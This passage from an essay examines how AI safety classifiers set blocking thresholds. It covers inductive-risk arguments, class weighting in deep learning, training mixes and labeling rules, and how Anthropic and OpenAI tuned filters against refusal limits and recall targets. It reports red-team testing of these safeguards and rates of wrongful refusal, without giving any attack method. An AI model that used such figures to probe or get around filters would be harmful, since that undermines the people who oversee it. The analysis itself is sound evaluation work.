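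Karaca treats imbalanced classes as a special case of unequal costs, since the rare class is usually the one that matters more, as with cancer. But a birdwatching app that overlooks a rare warbler does no more damage than one that mislabels a sparrow, and a weight calculated from the class counts ignores such exceptions. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue more generally in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that formal methods can't resolve certain trade-offs in scientific inquiry. Inverse-frequency weighting is a good example of a formal method that appears to resolve them.

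### When a miss could be catastrophic

Hardly anyone thinks that annoying a few hundred biologists is as bad as helping someone start a pandemic. One might say that, for harms like this, misses should so obviously be weighted far more heavily than false alarms that there is nothing to argue about.

This is correct for some decisions. In the earlier example of a million requests, Setting A is better than Setting B for anyone who considers a miss more than 300 times as bad as a wrongful block. Someone who puts the ratio at 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1,000,000 can both choose A without resolving their disagreement, though their choice still depends on a value judgment they share.

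The agreement ends when the engineers ask whether to be stricter than A, because "very large" is not precise enough to set a threshold. At 1,000 to 1, the system should block requests with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, which is 10 times the average risk in that traffic. At 1,000,000 to 1, it should block anything with more than a 0.0001% chance, which is a hundredth of the average risk. That could be most of the traffic, depending on how well the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

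Some of this disagreement is about facts. Most misses do not cause a catastrophe, because the person may have been bluffing, or may lack the skill or equipment to use the answer. The expected harm from one more miss is therefore the harm of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the miss leads to it. Two people who agree on how bad a pandemic would be could still differ by a factor of 1,000 in their estimates of that chance, and so in the ratio they choose. Better evidence on what attackers can do would narrow the gap without anyone changing their values.

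Another way to avoid the ratio is to use the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic as a general policy, since it amounts to assuming that the worst will happen. He did allow that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but admitted that he had no account of when. Attackers deliberately look for the worst case, so some extra pessimism about them is reasonable. But if every request has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, a strict minimax rule would have the company block all of them. No company that offers a service does that, so they all accept some risk of catastrophe in order to be useful.

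Someone must also decide which requests the large ratio applies to. It may be right for instructions on making a pathogen spread more easily and absurd for a school question about how vaccines work. If both belong to a category called "biology", the school question gets the threshold set for the pathogen instructions. Jeffrey's example of the child and the monkey raises the same problem, because one threshold is applied to cases with different stakes.

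### Choosing errors at scale

A judge deciding whether one post should come down can try to get it right, but a platform writing a rule for millions of posts knows it will get many of them wrong. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), a law review article, describes how this changed the way large platforms think about speech. They once focused on the speaker's right to each post, an approach Douek calls "posts-as-trumps". They now rely more on proportionality, which means weighing speech against other interests, and on probability, which means writing rules knowing that enforcement will produce errors. Such a platform chooses which kind of error to make more often, but not which individuals are affected.

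Fixing mistakes one by one therefore does not change the main decision. If a platform restores every post whose author successfully appeals, its classifier will keep making the same errors at the same rate. Douek argues in a later article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), that lawmakers should pay more attention to the decisions platforms make before any individual case comes up.

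The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. A safety classifier with a weight of 20 and a threshold of 0.5 blocks a request when the probability that it is harmful is above about 4.8%, which looks far too low by Blackstone's standard.

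The comparison fails mainly because a blocked request does far less harm than a prison sentence. The user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, and most people would accept a good deal of this inconvenience to prevent a serious crime. Airport security is a better analogy. Staff search many innocent people on very little suspicion because a search is brief and a bomb could kill many people. A trial also concerns a crime that has already happened, while a filter tries to prevent one. Blackstone's ratio becomes more relevant as the consequences for the user get worse. If a company bans people from a service they need for work, or reports them to the police, it should require a probability much higher than 4.8%.

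How many errors of each kind a classifier makes depends on the base rate of harmful requests. Blackstone's ratio therefore can't be carried over to classifiers as a target of ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction, which is how some people read it. In the example of a million requests, Setting B misses 20 harmful requests and wrongly blocks about 500 harmless ones. To reach ten misses per wrongful block while still missing 20, it could wrongly block only two of the 999,900 harmless requests. Courts start from a much higher base rate of guilt, since police and prosecutors have already dropped many of the weak cases.

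The accused also hears the evidence and can answer it before the verdict, whereas a filter's decision takes moments and usually comes with no explanation of the score. Blackstone published his number, and lawyers have argued about it ever since, but a number in a private training script is difficult to debate.

### Unexamined, or chosen by the wrong people

Rudner limited his argument to what accepting a hypothesis involves, and said that what actual scientists do "cannot be settled from the armchair". He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

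Betz gives the example of a scientist who rolls a die to make a choice that the evidence doesn't settle. It isn't clear that the scientist has made a value judgment, even if the result affects many people. An engineer who copies a weight from a tutorial is in much the same position. It is therefore more accurate to say that the weight has morally important effects and that only a value judgment could justify it than to say that choosing a weight is always a value judgment. Douglas's version of the argument still holds, because it concerns what scientists ought to consider, and someone who rolls a die over a decision that could hurt people has neglected that responsibility.

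Showing that a particular weight is unexamined requires looking at how the team chose it. Douglas notes that researchers usually take their significance levels from the tradition of their field or from a software package, and the popularity of default weights suggests that some engineers do the same. But Anthropic plainly thought about wrongful blocks when it gave Fable 5's classifiers a "safety margin". Karaca points out that people make such choices before training begins, so the choices can be investigated even when nobody can follow how a neural network arrived at its parameters. An outsider would need the training script and any record of the discussion. Even if a weight was unexamined, it may be about right.

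The argument from inductive risk can't settle who should have the authority to choose a weight. Douglas argues that scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, which gives engineers a reason to consider the consequences of errors but not the right to decide for others. Karaca advises developers to follow the risk tolerance of the classifier's intended users. This makes some sense for a bank that will lose its own money on bad loans, although rejected applicants might disagree. The "user" of a safety classifier, in Karaca's sense, is the company that runs it, so developers would be following the company's values even though many of the errors affect people who post, ask questions or get hurt.

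Betz comes closest to an argument about who should choose the weight. He wants science free of moral assumptions because, in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals rather than a handful of experts. If he is right, that counts against letting a company's engineers decide how much legitimate biology research to obstruct for the sake of public safety. But Betz was writing about scientific advice to governments, and private organizations routinely make value judgments about their own services. A gardening forum, for example, can tune its spam filter without a public mandate. The case for outside control is stronger when a filter affects people who never agreed to the risk, or when its users have no real alternative, and anyone making that case needs evidence about both.

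## How loss weights, training data and labels change a trained classifier

In theory, a class weight of 20 makes a classifier block any request with more than about a 4.8% chance of being harmful. This assumes that training finds the ideal score for each group of similar requests, which may not happen with a large neural network. The network can memorize its training examples, and the weight may then have little effect. Experiments on safety classifiers also suggest that the choice of training examples and the rules for labeling them can change a classifier's errors far more than the weight does.

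### Weights that wear off

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. They had 5,000 photos of each and tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network classified photos as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the weights had no clear relation to the classifications.

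On an average test photo, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same answer. Networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness. Still, a very large change in the weight seems to have affected the answers little more than a change in the random starting values.

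Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT to recognize when two sentences mean the same thing, and again the effect of the loss weights faded. But this took over 100 epochs, and engineers usually train BERT for three or four. So training for a safety classifier built on a language model will often end while the loss weights still have some effect.

How much effect the loss weights keep depends on training settings unrelated to how bad each error is. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of their influence. Dropout did not, although engineers often use it for the same purpose. It randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Two teams could both choose a weight of 20 and end up with different trade-offs between false positives and false negatives because one trained for longer or used a different penalty.

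Byrd and Lipton found that deleting training examples changed a network's answers more than weighting them did. When they removed some of the cat or dog examples, the network's answers shifted toward the other animal, and weights did not shift them back. The two methods are equivalent in theory, but they have different effects in a network that memorizes its data.

### Why memorizing cancels the weight

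A loss weight changes the ideal score only where the classifier cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and must give them the same score. A network that can distinguish all its training examples can score each one separately, so the ideal score for each is 0 or 1 whatever the weight.

Mislabeled examples don't necessarily restore the conflict. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels so that no rule could sort the photos perfectly, but the network memorized the wrong labels too.

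The network still has to draw a boundary somewhere between the examples it has memorized, and this decides what happens to new requests. Let the margin m of an example be how strongly the network favors the correct label, measured in log-odds. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is about e^(−m). With a weight w it becomes

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 20 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log 20, or about 3, from the example's margin. This matters a lot when margins are around 5. But a network that already classifies everything correctly can always reduce its loss by increasing the margins, and once they reach 100, a difference of 3 hardly moves the boundary.

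Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for simple linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, training eventually finds the one farthest from the nearest examples, and the weights affect only how quickly it does so. This can be very slow, because the remaining gap in their bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. Halving the gap could mean going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights do change which boundary training finds.

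The weights do not affect the final boundary, which is the one farthest from the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 20 is like adding 19 copies of it at the same point, so the nearest examples stay where they are. Deleting examples can move the boundary because it can remove some of the nearest ones.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021), which explains the argument about copies, attributes the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. If the loss at a large margin m were 1/m instead of e^(−m), an example with a weight of 20 would need 20 times the margin of an unweighted one to have the same loss, and that ratio wouldn't shrink as margins grow. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, a loss of this kind beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

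With the new loss, however, the weight should, according to the theory, be roughly the cube of the class imbalance, not the cost ratio. If one class is 10 times as common as the other, the rare class gets a weight of about 1,000. Reading that number in a training script as a cost ratio would be a serious mistake.

Another common method is to keep a large trained network and retrain only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights still work here but have to be larger than the usual ratio of common to rare examples. If π is the share of examples in the rare class and δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of training examples, the weight that makes the two error rates equal is

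(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ / (2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives 7, while the usual ratio is 4. If δ is 2π or more, no weight can equalize the error rates. For a layer with 768 inputs and data that is 1% harmful, the engineers would need more than 38,400 examples before any weight could do so. The exact formula assumes squared-error loss and idealized data, but experiments on photos also needed heavier weights when there were fewer examples.

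Weights can still do harm, and engineers can't ignore them. A weight may reflect the ratio the engineers wanted, but they can only find the actual ratio by testing the finished classifier.

### Changing only the weights

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, ran one of the few experiments that isolate the effect of class weights in a safety classifier. They trained Baszta, a Polish model that scores text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, once without class weights and once with them, and kept everything else the same. The weights were based on how rare each category was and ranged from 0.82 for sexual content to 0.94 for self-harm. If harmless examples were weighted at 1 minus these values, as in the usual form of this loss, missing a self-harm text counted about 16 times as much as a false alarm.

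They tested both versions on held-out text similar to the training data and on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 hostile prompts written in a different style. The overall scores below are macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

| | Without class weights | With class weights |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text, overall | 0.9111 | 0.9136 |
| Gadzi Język, overall | 0.699 | 0.656 |
| Gadzi Język, crime | 0.965 | 0.984 |
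| Gadzi Język, self-harm | 0.820 | 0.824 |
| Gadzi Język, hate | 0.575 | 0.439 |
| Gadzi Język, sexual content | 0.606 | 0.462 |
| Calibration error on Gadzi Język (lower is better) | 0.092 | 0.133 |

A team that tested only on familiar text would have kept the loss weights, even though the version trained with them did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

Górski and colleagues set new thresholds for each version after training, which would cancel out a simple shift in the balance between wrongful blocks and misses. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether weighting trades one for the other as the theory predicts. It mostly shows the weights' side effects on how well the classifier ranks and scores text, which were bad on Gadzi Język. This supports Elkan's advice to train on the data as given and weigh the two kinds of error afterwards.

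The evidence is limited, though, because about 97% of the prompts in Gadzi Język involve crime, only four involve vulgarity, and the researchers had already used the set to choose their best model. On four other Polish datasets, the weighted version did better on one (0.687 against 0.671), clearly worse on two and about the same on the fourth.

Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, tried weighting individual examples instead of classes. They reasoned that if ten people split 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic, either answer is defensible, but if they agree 10–0, getting it wrong is a clear failure. Under their formula, an error on the unanimous comment counts about seven times as much as an error on the split one.

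The study compared ordinary training with several methods that use the costs of errors, including weighting the loss, resampling the data and moving the threshold. The data covered online comments, injured turkeys, blood pressure and wild plants. None of the methods was consistently better than ordinary training. Weighting the loss cut the cost of errors from 4.2% to 3.6% of the maximum for turkeys, raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% for plants, and made almost no difference for comments.

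One reason may be that there was little left to gain. On the comments, a simple classifier got 5.3% of cases wrong, but these errors made up only 1.8% of the possible loss, because most were on comments that had also divided the annotators. Kang and Mussmann suggest that weighting helps only when a model can predict from the input which errors will carry a high loss. Weighting did help on artificial data they built to have this property.

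The worst method was focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right with confidence. At its stronger settings, the cost rose to between 82% and 97% on the real datasets, compared with about 50% for random guessing. This may be peculiar to their setup, since Baszta's best version used a mild focal loss without trouble.

### Changing the mix of examples

Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, built a filter called TWGuard by further training Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, on Taiwanese prompts. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, compared a training set in which 7.18% of prompts were harmful with two in which about half were. Some of the harmful prompts were ones that another AI model had made by rewriting safe prompts, and one of the balanced sets left these out. The test had 133 harmful prompts and 532 harmless ones, and the reported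 rates correspond to these counts:

| Training set | Size | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% harmful | 16,267 | 125 | 1 |
| Balanced, with rewritten prompts | 2,336 | 128 | 5 |
| Balanced, without them | 1,078 | 130 | 9 |

Raising the harmful share of the training data from 7.18% to 50% multiplies the odds of harm by about 13. As theory predicts, the balanced classifiers caught more harmful examples and wrongly flagged more harmless ones. But the first two rows differ by only three catches and four false alarms, and the first training set is seven times as large as the second. The extra data may explain some of the improvement in false alarms.

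Chu and colleagues call the 7.18% the natural distribution because it resembles the rate in an earlier study of conversations with AI. In their own chat data, automated screening and human review found only 48 harmful prompts among 21,012, or about 0.2%. They raised the share by adding harmful posts from a discussion board and the rewritten prompts. Even a mix described as natural can therefore include a choice about how readily the classifier should flag prompts.

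The data used to set thresholds raises the same problem. When Górski and colleagues fitted Baszta's thresholds on part of Gadzi Język, which has almost no harmless text, the best threshold for crime was 0.025, and the classifier then flagged every safe text as crime. They had to refit the thresholds on data that included safe text, which made the classifier usable, but it then caught less harmful text.

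### How Qwen3Guard defines "controversial"

Qwen (2025), the AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, used the effect of the data mix to add a third label, "controversial", to the safe and unsafe labels of its safety classifier, Qwen3Guard. In early experiments, the team found that doubling the number of safe examples in an even mix made the model label some borderline cases safe instead of unsafe. The theory predicts this change, because doubling the safe examples halves the odds that a training example is unsafe. An ideal classifier would then flag only cases that had more than a two-thirds chance of being unsafe in the original data, instead of more than a half.

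The team then built the new label as follows:

1. It split the training data, about 1.19 million examples in all, into two halves.
2. On the first half, it trained a strict model and a loose model, using different mixes of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Both models labeled the second half. Where they agreed, the example kept that label, and where they disagreed, it became "controversial".
4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process.

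Qwen's policy defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on which people may disagree, but the procedure finds examples whose label changes with the mix of safe and unsafe training examples. If the strict model had seen two unsafe examples for every safe one, and the loose model the reverse, then with ideal training "controversial" would mean a probability of harm between one third and two thirds. More extreme mixes would widen that range and make more content controversial, even if nobody's opinion of the content changed. Qwen chose the mixes by their results on validation data and didn't publish the ratios.

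The published description also contradicts the team's earlier finding that extra safe examples make a model more permissive. It says the strict model had extra safe examples and the loose model had extra unsafe ones, so the two are probably swapped. The mix-up wouldn't change which examples became controversial, because that depends on whether the models disagree, not on which one is strict. But anyone who followed the description to train a strict classifier would probably get a loose one.

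Qwen3Guard's users decide how to treat its middle label, "controversial". Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. Which mode works better depends on whose labels it is tested against. For a mid-sized version, strict mode scored an F1 of 90.9 on Aegis, a dataset of prompts, and loose mode scored 75.3. On ToxicChat, another set of prompts, strict mode scored 66.2 and loose mode scored 80.9.

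Qwen's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each dataset. This gives the largest model an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts. Using either mode throughout gives about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing classifier. A company deploying the model doesn't know the correct labels in advance, so it can't switch to the better mode for each request.

The increase in false positives from strict mode varies just as much. In the Taiwanese test, strict mode flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts, about three times as many as loose mode. When Górski and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard on a large set of Polish posts, counting posts it labelled controversial as flagged raised the false-positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%.

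### Disputed labels

A majority vote is only one way to settle disagreements among annotators. If 40% of people would call a comment harmful and three randomly chosen annotators judge it, a majority vote will label it harmful about 35% of the time. Requiring all three to call it harmful lowers that to about 6%, and requiring only one raises it to about 78%.

Switching from the first rule to the last multiplies the odds of a harmful label by about 53, which has the same effect on these comments as a class weight of 53. Switching rules has no effect on comments that everyone agrees on. Unlike an ordinary class weight, a labeling rule can therefore make a classifier much stricter about disputed content without changing how it treats clear cases.

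Some teams leave disputed cases out of their data. At least two annotators labeled each prompt for TWGuard and settled disagreements by discussion. Chu and colleagues then excluded prompts that were still "Not Sure" or that fell outside their criteria. Of the 2,009 discussion-board posts they sent for labeling, 420 are not in the final data. If many of these were borderline, the test was easier than real use.

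Instructions can also make annotators weigh wrongful blocks against misses as they label each prompt. Chu and colleagues asked their annotators to separate prompts that a filter should block from sensitive ones that the AI model could handle itself, because blocking too much would make the service less useful.

What counts as harmful also varies from place to place. Of the 21 harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard flagged in strict mode in the Taiwanese test, 18 were about politics. One was a request for the AI model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine. The Taiwanese annotators considered this ordinary civic discussion. Lowering Qwen3Guard's weight on harmful examples would have made it more permissive about everything, but the disagreement was mostly about politics.

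Averaging opinions can also hide who held the minority view. Kang and Mussmann warn that annotators may disagree about a comment because it concerns a group that few of them belong to. Giving little weight to errors on disputed comments would then make errors affecting that group look unimportant.

### Policies that the model reads

Some newer classifiers take a written policy along with each text and judge the text against it, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that policy experts used to write guidelines for machine-learning teams to turn into labeled data and a trained model, whereas now the guidelines go straight into the model's instructions. A policy writer who adds an exception therefore changes the classifier's errors directly.

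One such model is CoPE, which has 9 billion parameters and answers only whether a text breaks the given policy. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained it on policies that contradict each other. An insult might break a policy that bans all slights against many groups but be allowed under one that bans only violent threats. Since the correct answer depends on the policy, the model can't succeed by learning a general idea of what is offensive. The researchers wrote a moderate policy and four variants of differing strictness for each of seven subjects. For some subjects, they also made further versions with small changes, such as removing one protected group.

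This only works if the policies are clear. To check a draft, the team had an AI model reword it without changing its meaning, then had an automated labeling tool apply both versions to the same texts. They reviewed the texts that got different labels and revised the policy until the F1 score between the two sets of labels exceeded 0.9. At 0.9, for every 90 texts that both versions flag, there are 20 that only one flags, so wording alone can decide a fair number of borderline cases. The check also misses any text that the tool mislabels under both wordings.

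*Case as Judge* (2026) likewise warns that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same content. It proposes comparing new content with stored cases, each of which counts as a vote for its label. Operators then change the policy by relabeling cases. This avoids the wording problem, but someone still has to label the borderline cases.

Models given the same policy can differ in how many violations they miss and how many texts they wrongly flag. In CoPE's test on harassment, OpenAI's GPT-4o made no false flags but caught only 17% of violations. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from Meta, caught 87%, but only 35% of the texts it flagged were violations. CoPE was in between, with 78% recall and 69% precision. The labels came from Chakrabarti and colleagues' own process, which may favor CoPE but wouldn't explain the gap between the other two models. A policy can define harassment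 without specifying how sure a model should be before flagging a text, in which case the threshold depends on the model's training.

OpenAI released two larger models of this type in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they reason about a policy that the developer supplies and then classify the text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which the model is given several policies at once and gets credit only if it is right about all of them. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. A model can score this low even if it is usually right about each policy. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only about 47% of the time,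 if its errors were independent.

In the Taiwanese test, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, using Llama Guard's policy, wrongly flagged 7.0% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.6%. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on many labeled examples can still do better on some complex risks. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that supplying a policy is not stable enough by itself and needs thorough testing. Before adopting a new policy text, an operator should at least test it on a fixed set of labeled examples and count the false positives and false negatives.

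### Which setting matters most

The largest improvements came from better training examples. Górski and colleagues found that varying a range of training settings changed Baszta's score on Gadzi Język by only 0.4 percentage points, while fixing an error in how they loaded one dataset's labels raised it by 4.6 points. Most of their training texts were statements, but the test prompts were commands such as "Write how...". Adding artificial crime requests phrased as commands raised the score for crime by about 40 points.

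TWGuard shows the same pattern. Before its extra training on Taiwanese prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 75 of the 133 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. Afterwards it caught 125 and wrongly flagged one. The choice between the natural and balanced mixes changed the results by three or four prompts in each direction.

Good examples reduce both kinds of error, so they don't determine how a classifier trades one against the other. The largest measured effect on that tradeoff came from the treatment of borderline content. For example, counting "controversial" Polish posts as harmful multiplied false alarms by six. Class weights had smaller and less predictable effects, and in Baszta they mostly worsened results on unfamiliar text. This ranking is tentative, because no study here varied the examples, labels, mix and weights of a single classifier and measured both kinds of error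 each time. But an outsider who wants to know why a classifier is strict should probably ask for its labeling rules and a sample of its borderline cases before its class weight.

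## How developers and platforms set the blocking threshold

A company can set a threshold by limiting wrongful blocks and catching as many harmful cases as it can within that limit. Or it can choose what share of harmful cases to catch and accept however many wrongful blocks result. Anthropic has documented the first approach and OpenAI the second. Neither has published how many wrongful blocks it would accept to prevent one missed harmful case.

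### Anthropic's limits on refusals

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe filters that Anthropic trained to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical weapons. One classifier reads the user's request and another reads the model's answer as the model writes it. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that stopped the most attempts to get around the safeguards, as long as the whole system stayed within three limits:

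- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models
- wrongful refusals in at most 5% of WildChat's single-question chats
- at most 5 points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

The resulting system refused over 95% of the attacks in a test set, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. On 5,000 real conversations from the Claude app, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so another sample of the same size might easily have given 12 or 26.

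The paper says that false-positive rates should be low enough to avoid frustrating legitimate users, but doesn't explain why the limits are 0.5 and 5 points. Any such limit implies a relative weighting of false positives and false negatives, but an outsider can't calculate it without the error rates at neighboring thresholds and the base rate of harm.

When the limit on refusals is fixed, a worse classifier misses more attacks. The researchers trained one version without the examples they had generated from a written list of harmless topics, such as high-school chemistry. That version stopped far fewer attacks, probably because it was worse at recognizing harmless requests and needed a higher threshold to stay within the limit.

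An early prototype had no such limit. Its developers put robustness first, and it refused about 44% of Claude traffic. Outside testers attacked this version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one technique that worked on all ten of the dangerous questions they were given. The paper's best-known result therefore comes from a filter far too strict to deploy. A retrained version refused about 1.74% of traffic and resisted a sample of the testers' old prompts better, but the testers never got to adapt their attacks to it.

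A limit on average refusals also allows the errors to fall mostly on a small group. The final classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry-related WildChat conversations, about nine times the increase in general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the errors came partly from limited accuracy and not just from how cautiously the classifiers were set.

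### A cheap check before an expensive one

Cunningham and colleagues, whose later system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 puts a linear probe in front of a larger classifier, also began with a limit on refusals. They calibrated their first test systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then paid testers to attack them. Because the systems refused at roughly the same rate, the results show which design misses the fewest attacks.

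One of these test systems had a small classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and applied the 0.1% limit to the larger one, which could block requests. The larger classifier never receives an attack that the small one misses, so if the small one catches 98% of attacks and the larger one catches 90% of those, the system catches about 88%.

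In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic in "shadow" mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of traffic, which is less than 1% of what the probe escalated. That figure includes correct refusals, but the paper does not report how many. If one exchange in 10,000 was harmful and the system caught them all, four out of five refusals would have been mistakes.

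The paper compares this 0.05% with the 0.38% from the year before, a fall of almost 90%. Its own tests of different designs suggest a smaller improvement:

| Design | Refused on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 0.038% | 8.9 |
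| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system refused about a third less than the previous generation in this table. Much of the apparent fall since 2025 may therefore come from a tighter limit on refusals, or from changes in the traffic and the models. The final system refused more than the design before it. It had fewer vulnerabilities per attempt, but with only one found in about 198,000 attempts, against five in 569,000 for the earlier design, the difference could be luck.

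The first three designs had the same 0.1% limit on WildChat, but their refusal rates on real traffic differed by a factor of two. Calibrating on a public dataset therefore only roughly controls the number of real refusals.

The probe's training also favored one kind of error over the other. Since the system checks the score continuously, a single high score is enough to stop an answer, and a long harmless answer gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and weighted the loss at each position t by

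w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the averaged score in log-odds, the sum runs over all positions in the text, and τ was set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm dominates the loss. In a harmful answer, an innocent opening paragraph hardly counts, so the probe can score it as harmless without much penalty. The researchers chose this formula because of how streaming works, not because they had estimated how bad a false alarm is. It still affects how often the probe interrupts harmless users, and nobody would find it by looking for a class weight.

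For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic later accepted far more wrongful blocks, as its "safety margin" shows.

### OpenAI's minimum recall

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for users. According to the system card, OpenAI's report on the product's testing and safeguards, a fast classifier first checks whether content is about biology. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. If the classifier flags something, a slower reasoning model decides how dangerous it is and whether the user may see it.

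| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier (is it about biology?) | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model (is it dangerous?), on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

On the difficult examples, for every 100 dangerous items, the reasoning model caught about 84 and wrongly flagged about 46 harmless ones. OpenAI said that it "put safety first by optimizing for high recall" and that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

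The 95% minimum applies only to recognizing biology. The system blocks content only when both models flag it, so it would catch about 80% of dangerous content if the two models' errors were independent and these rates held in practice. The precision figures don't show how often ordinary users get blocked, because OpenAI filled the second test with borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version.

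A month later, OpenAI used the same classifiers to guard GPT-5 and reprinted the same figures without repeating the tests. GPT-5 was a general-purpose model that outside developers could also build on, so its users may well have asked a different mix of biology questions. That would have changed the precision even if the classifiers stayed the same. OpenAI did say that its policy erred on the conservative side and was more likely to refuse harmless requests than to allow harmful ones.

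OpenAI's later system cards give less information about wrongful blocks. The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 describes a similar monitor for cybersecurity but gives no recall or threshold for it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 81.6% of high-risk cybersecurity ones. It gives no precision or false-positive rate, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%. OpenAI may have accepted more misses in cybersecurity because so many legitimate professionals work on hacking, or the harmful requests may be harder to recognize. The recall figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

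OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an outside test that shows the trade-off more clearly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. If 1% of biology requests are harmful and these rates hold for them, then out of 10,000 requests Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful ones than Sol and about 366 more harmless ones, or about 22 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request refused. On these figures, the change was an improvement only for someone who considers allowing a harmful request more than 22 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Some of the change probably comes from Astra's own training, since the test counts the model's refusals as well as blocks by the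 filters.

OpenAI also sets different limits for different users. Astra refuses more dual-use requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk, while vetted security professionals can apply for a looser setting called Daybreak Blue. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a security flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. This partly solves Jeffrey's problem of applying one threshold to people with different stakes. But it also makes access depend heavily on how OpenAI classifies accounts, and the company says only that its thresholds for acting against accounts vary between products and will change.

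For Astra, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report that OpenAI keeps partly secret because the details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold exact thresholds, but I doubt an overall false-positive rate would help an attacker much. OpenAI also consulted outside cybersecurity advisers on GPT-5.5. They recommended, for example, that people still be able to look for vulnerabilities in their own software for defensive use. Such advice affects which errors the system makes but doesn't set a numerical threshold.

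### Moderation services that other companies use

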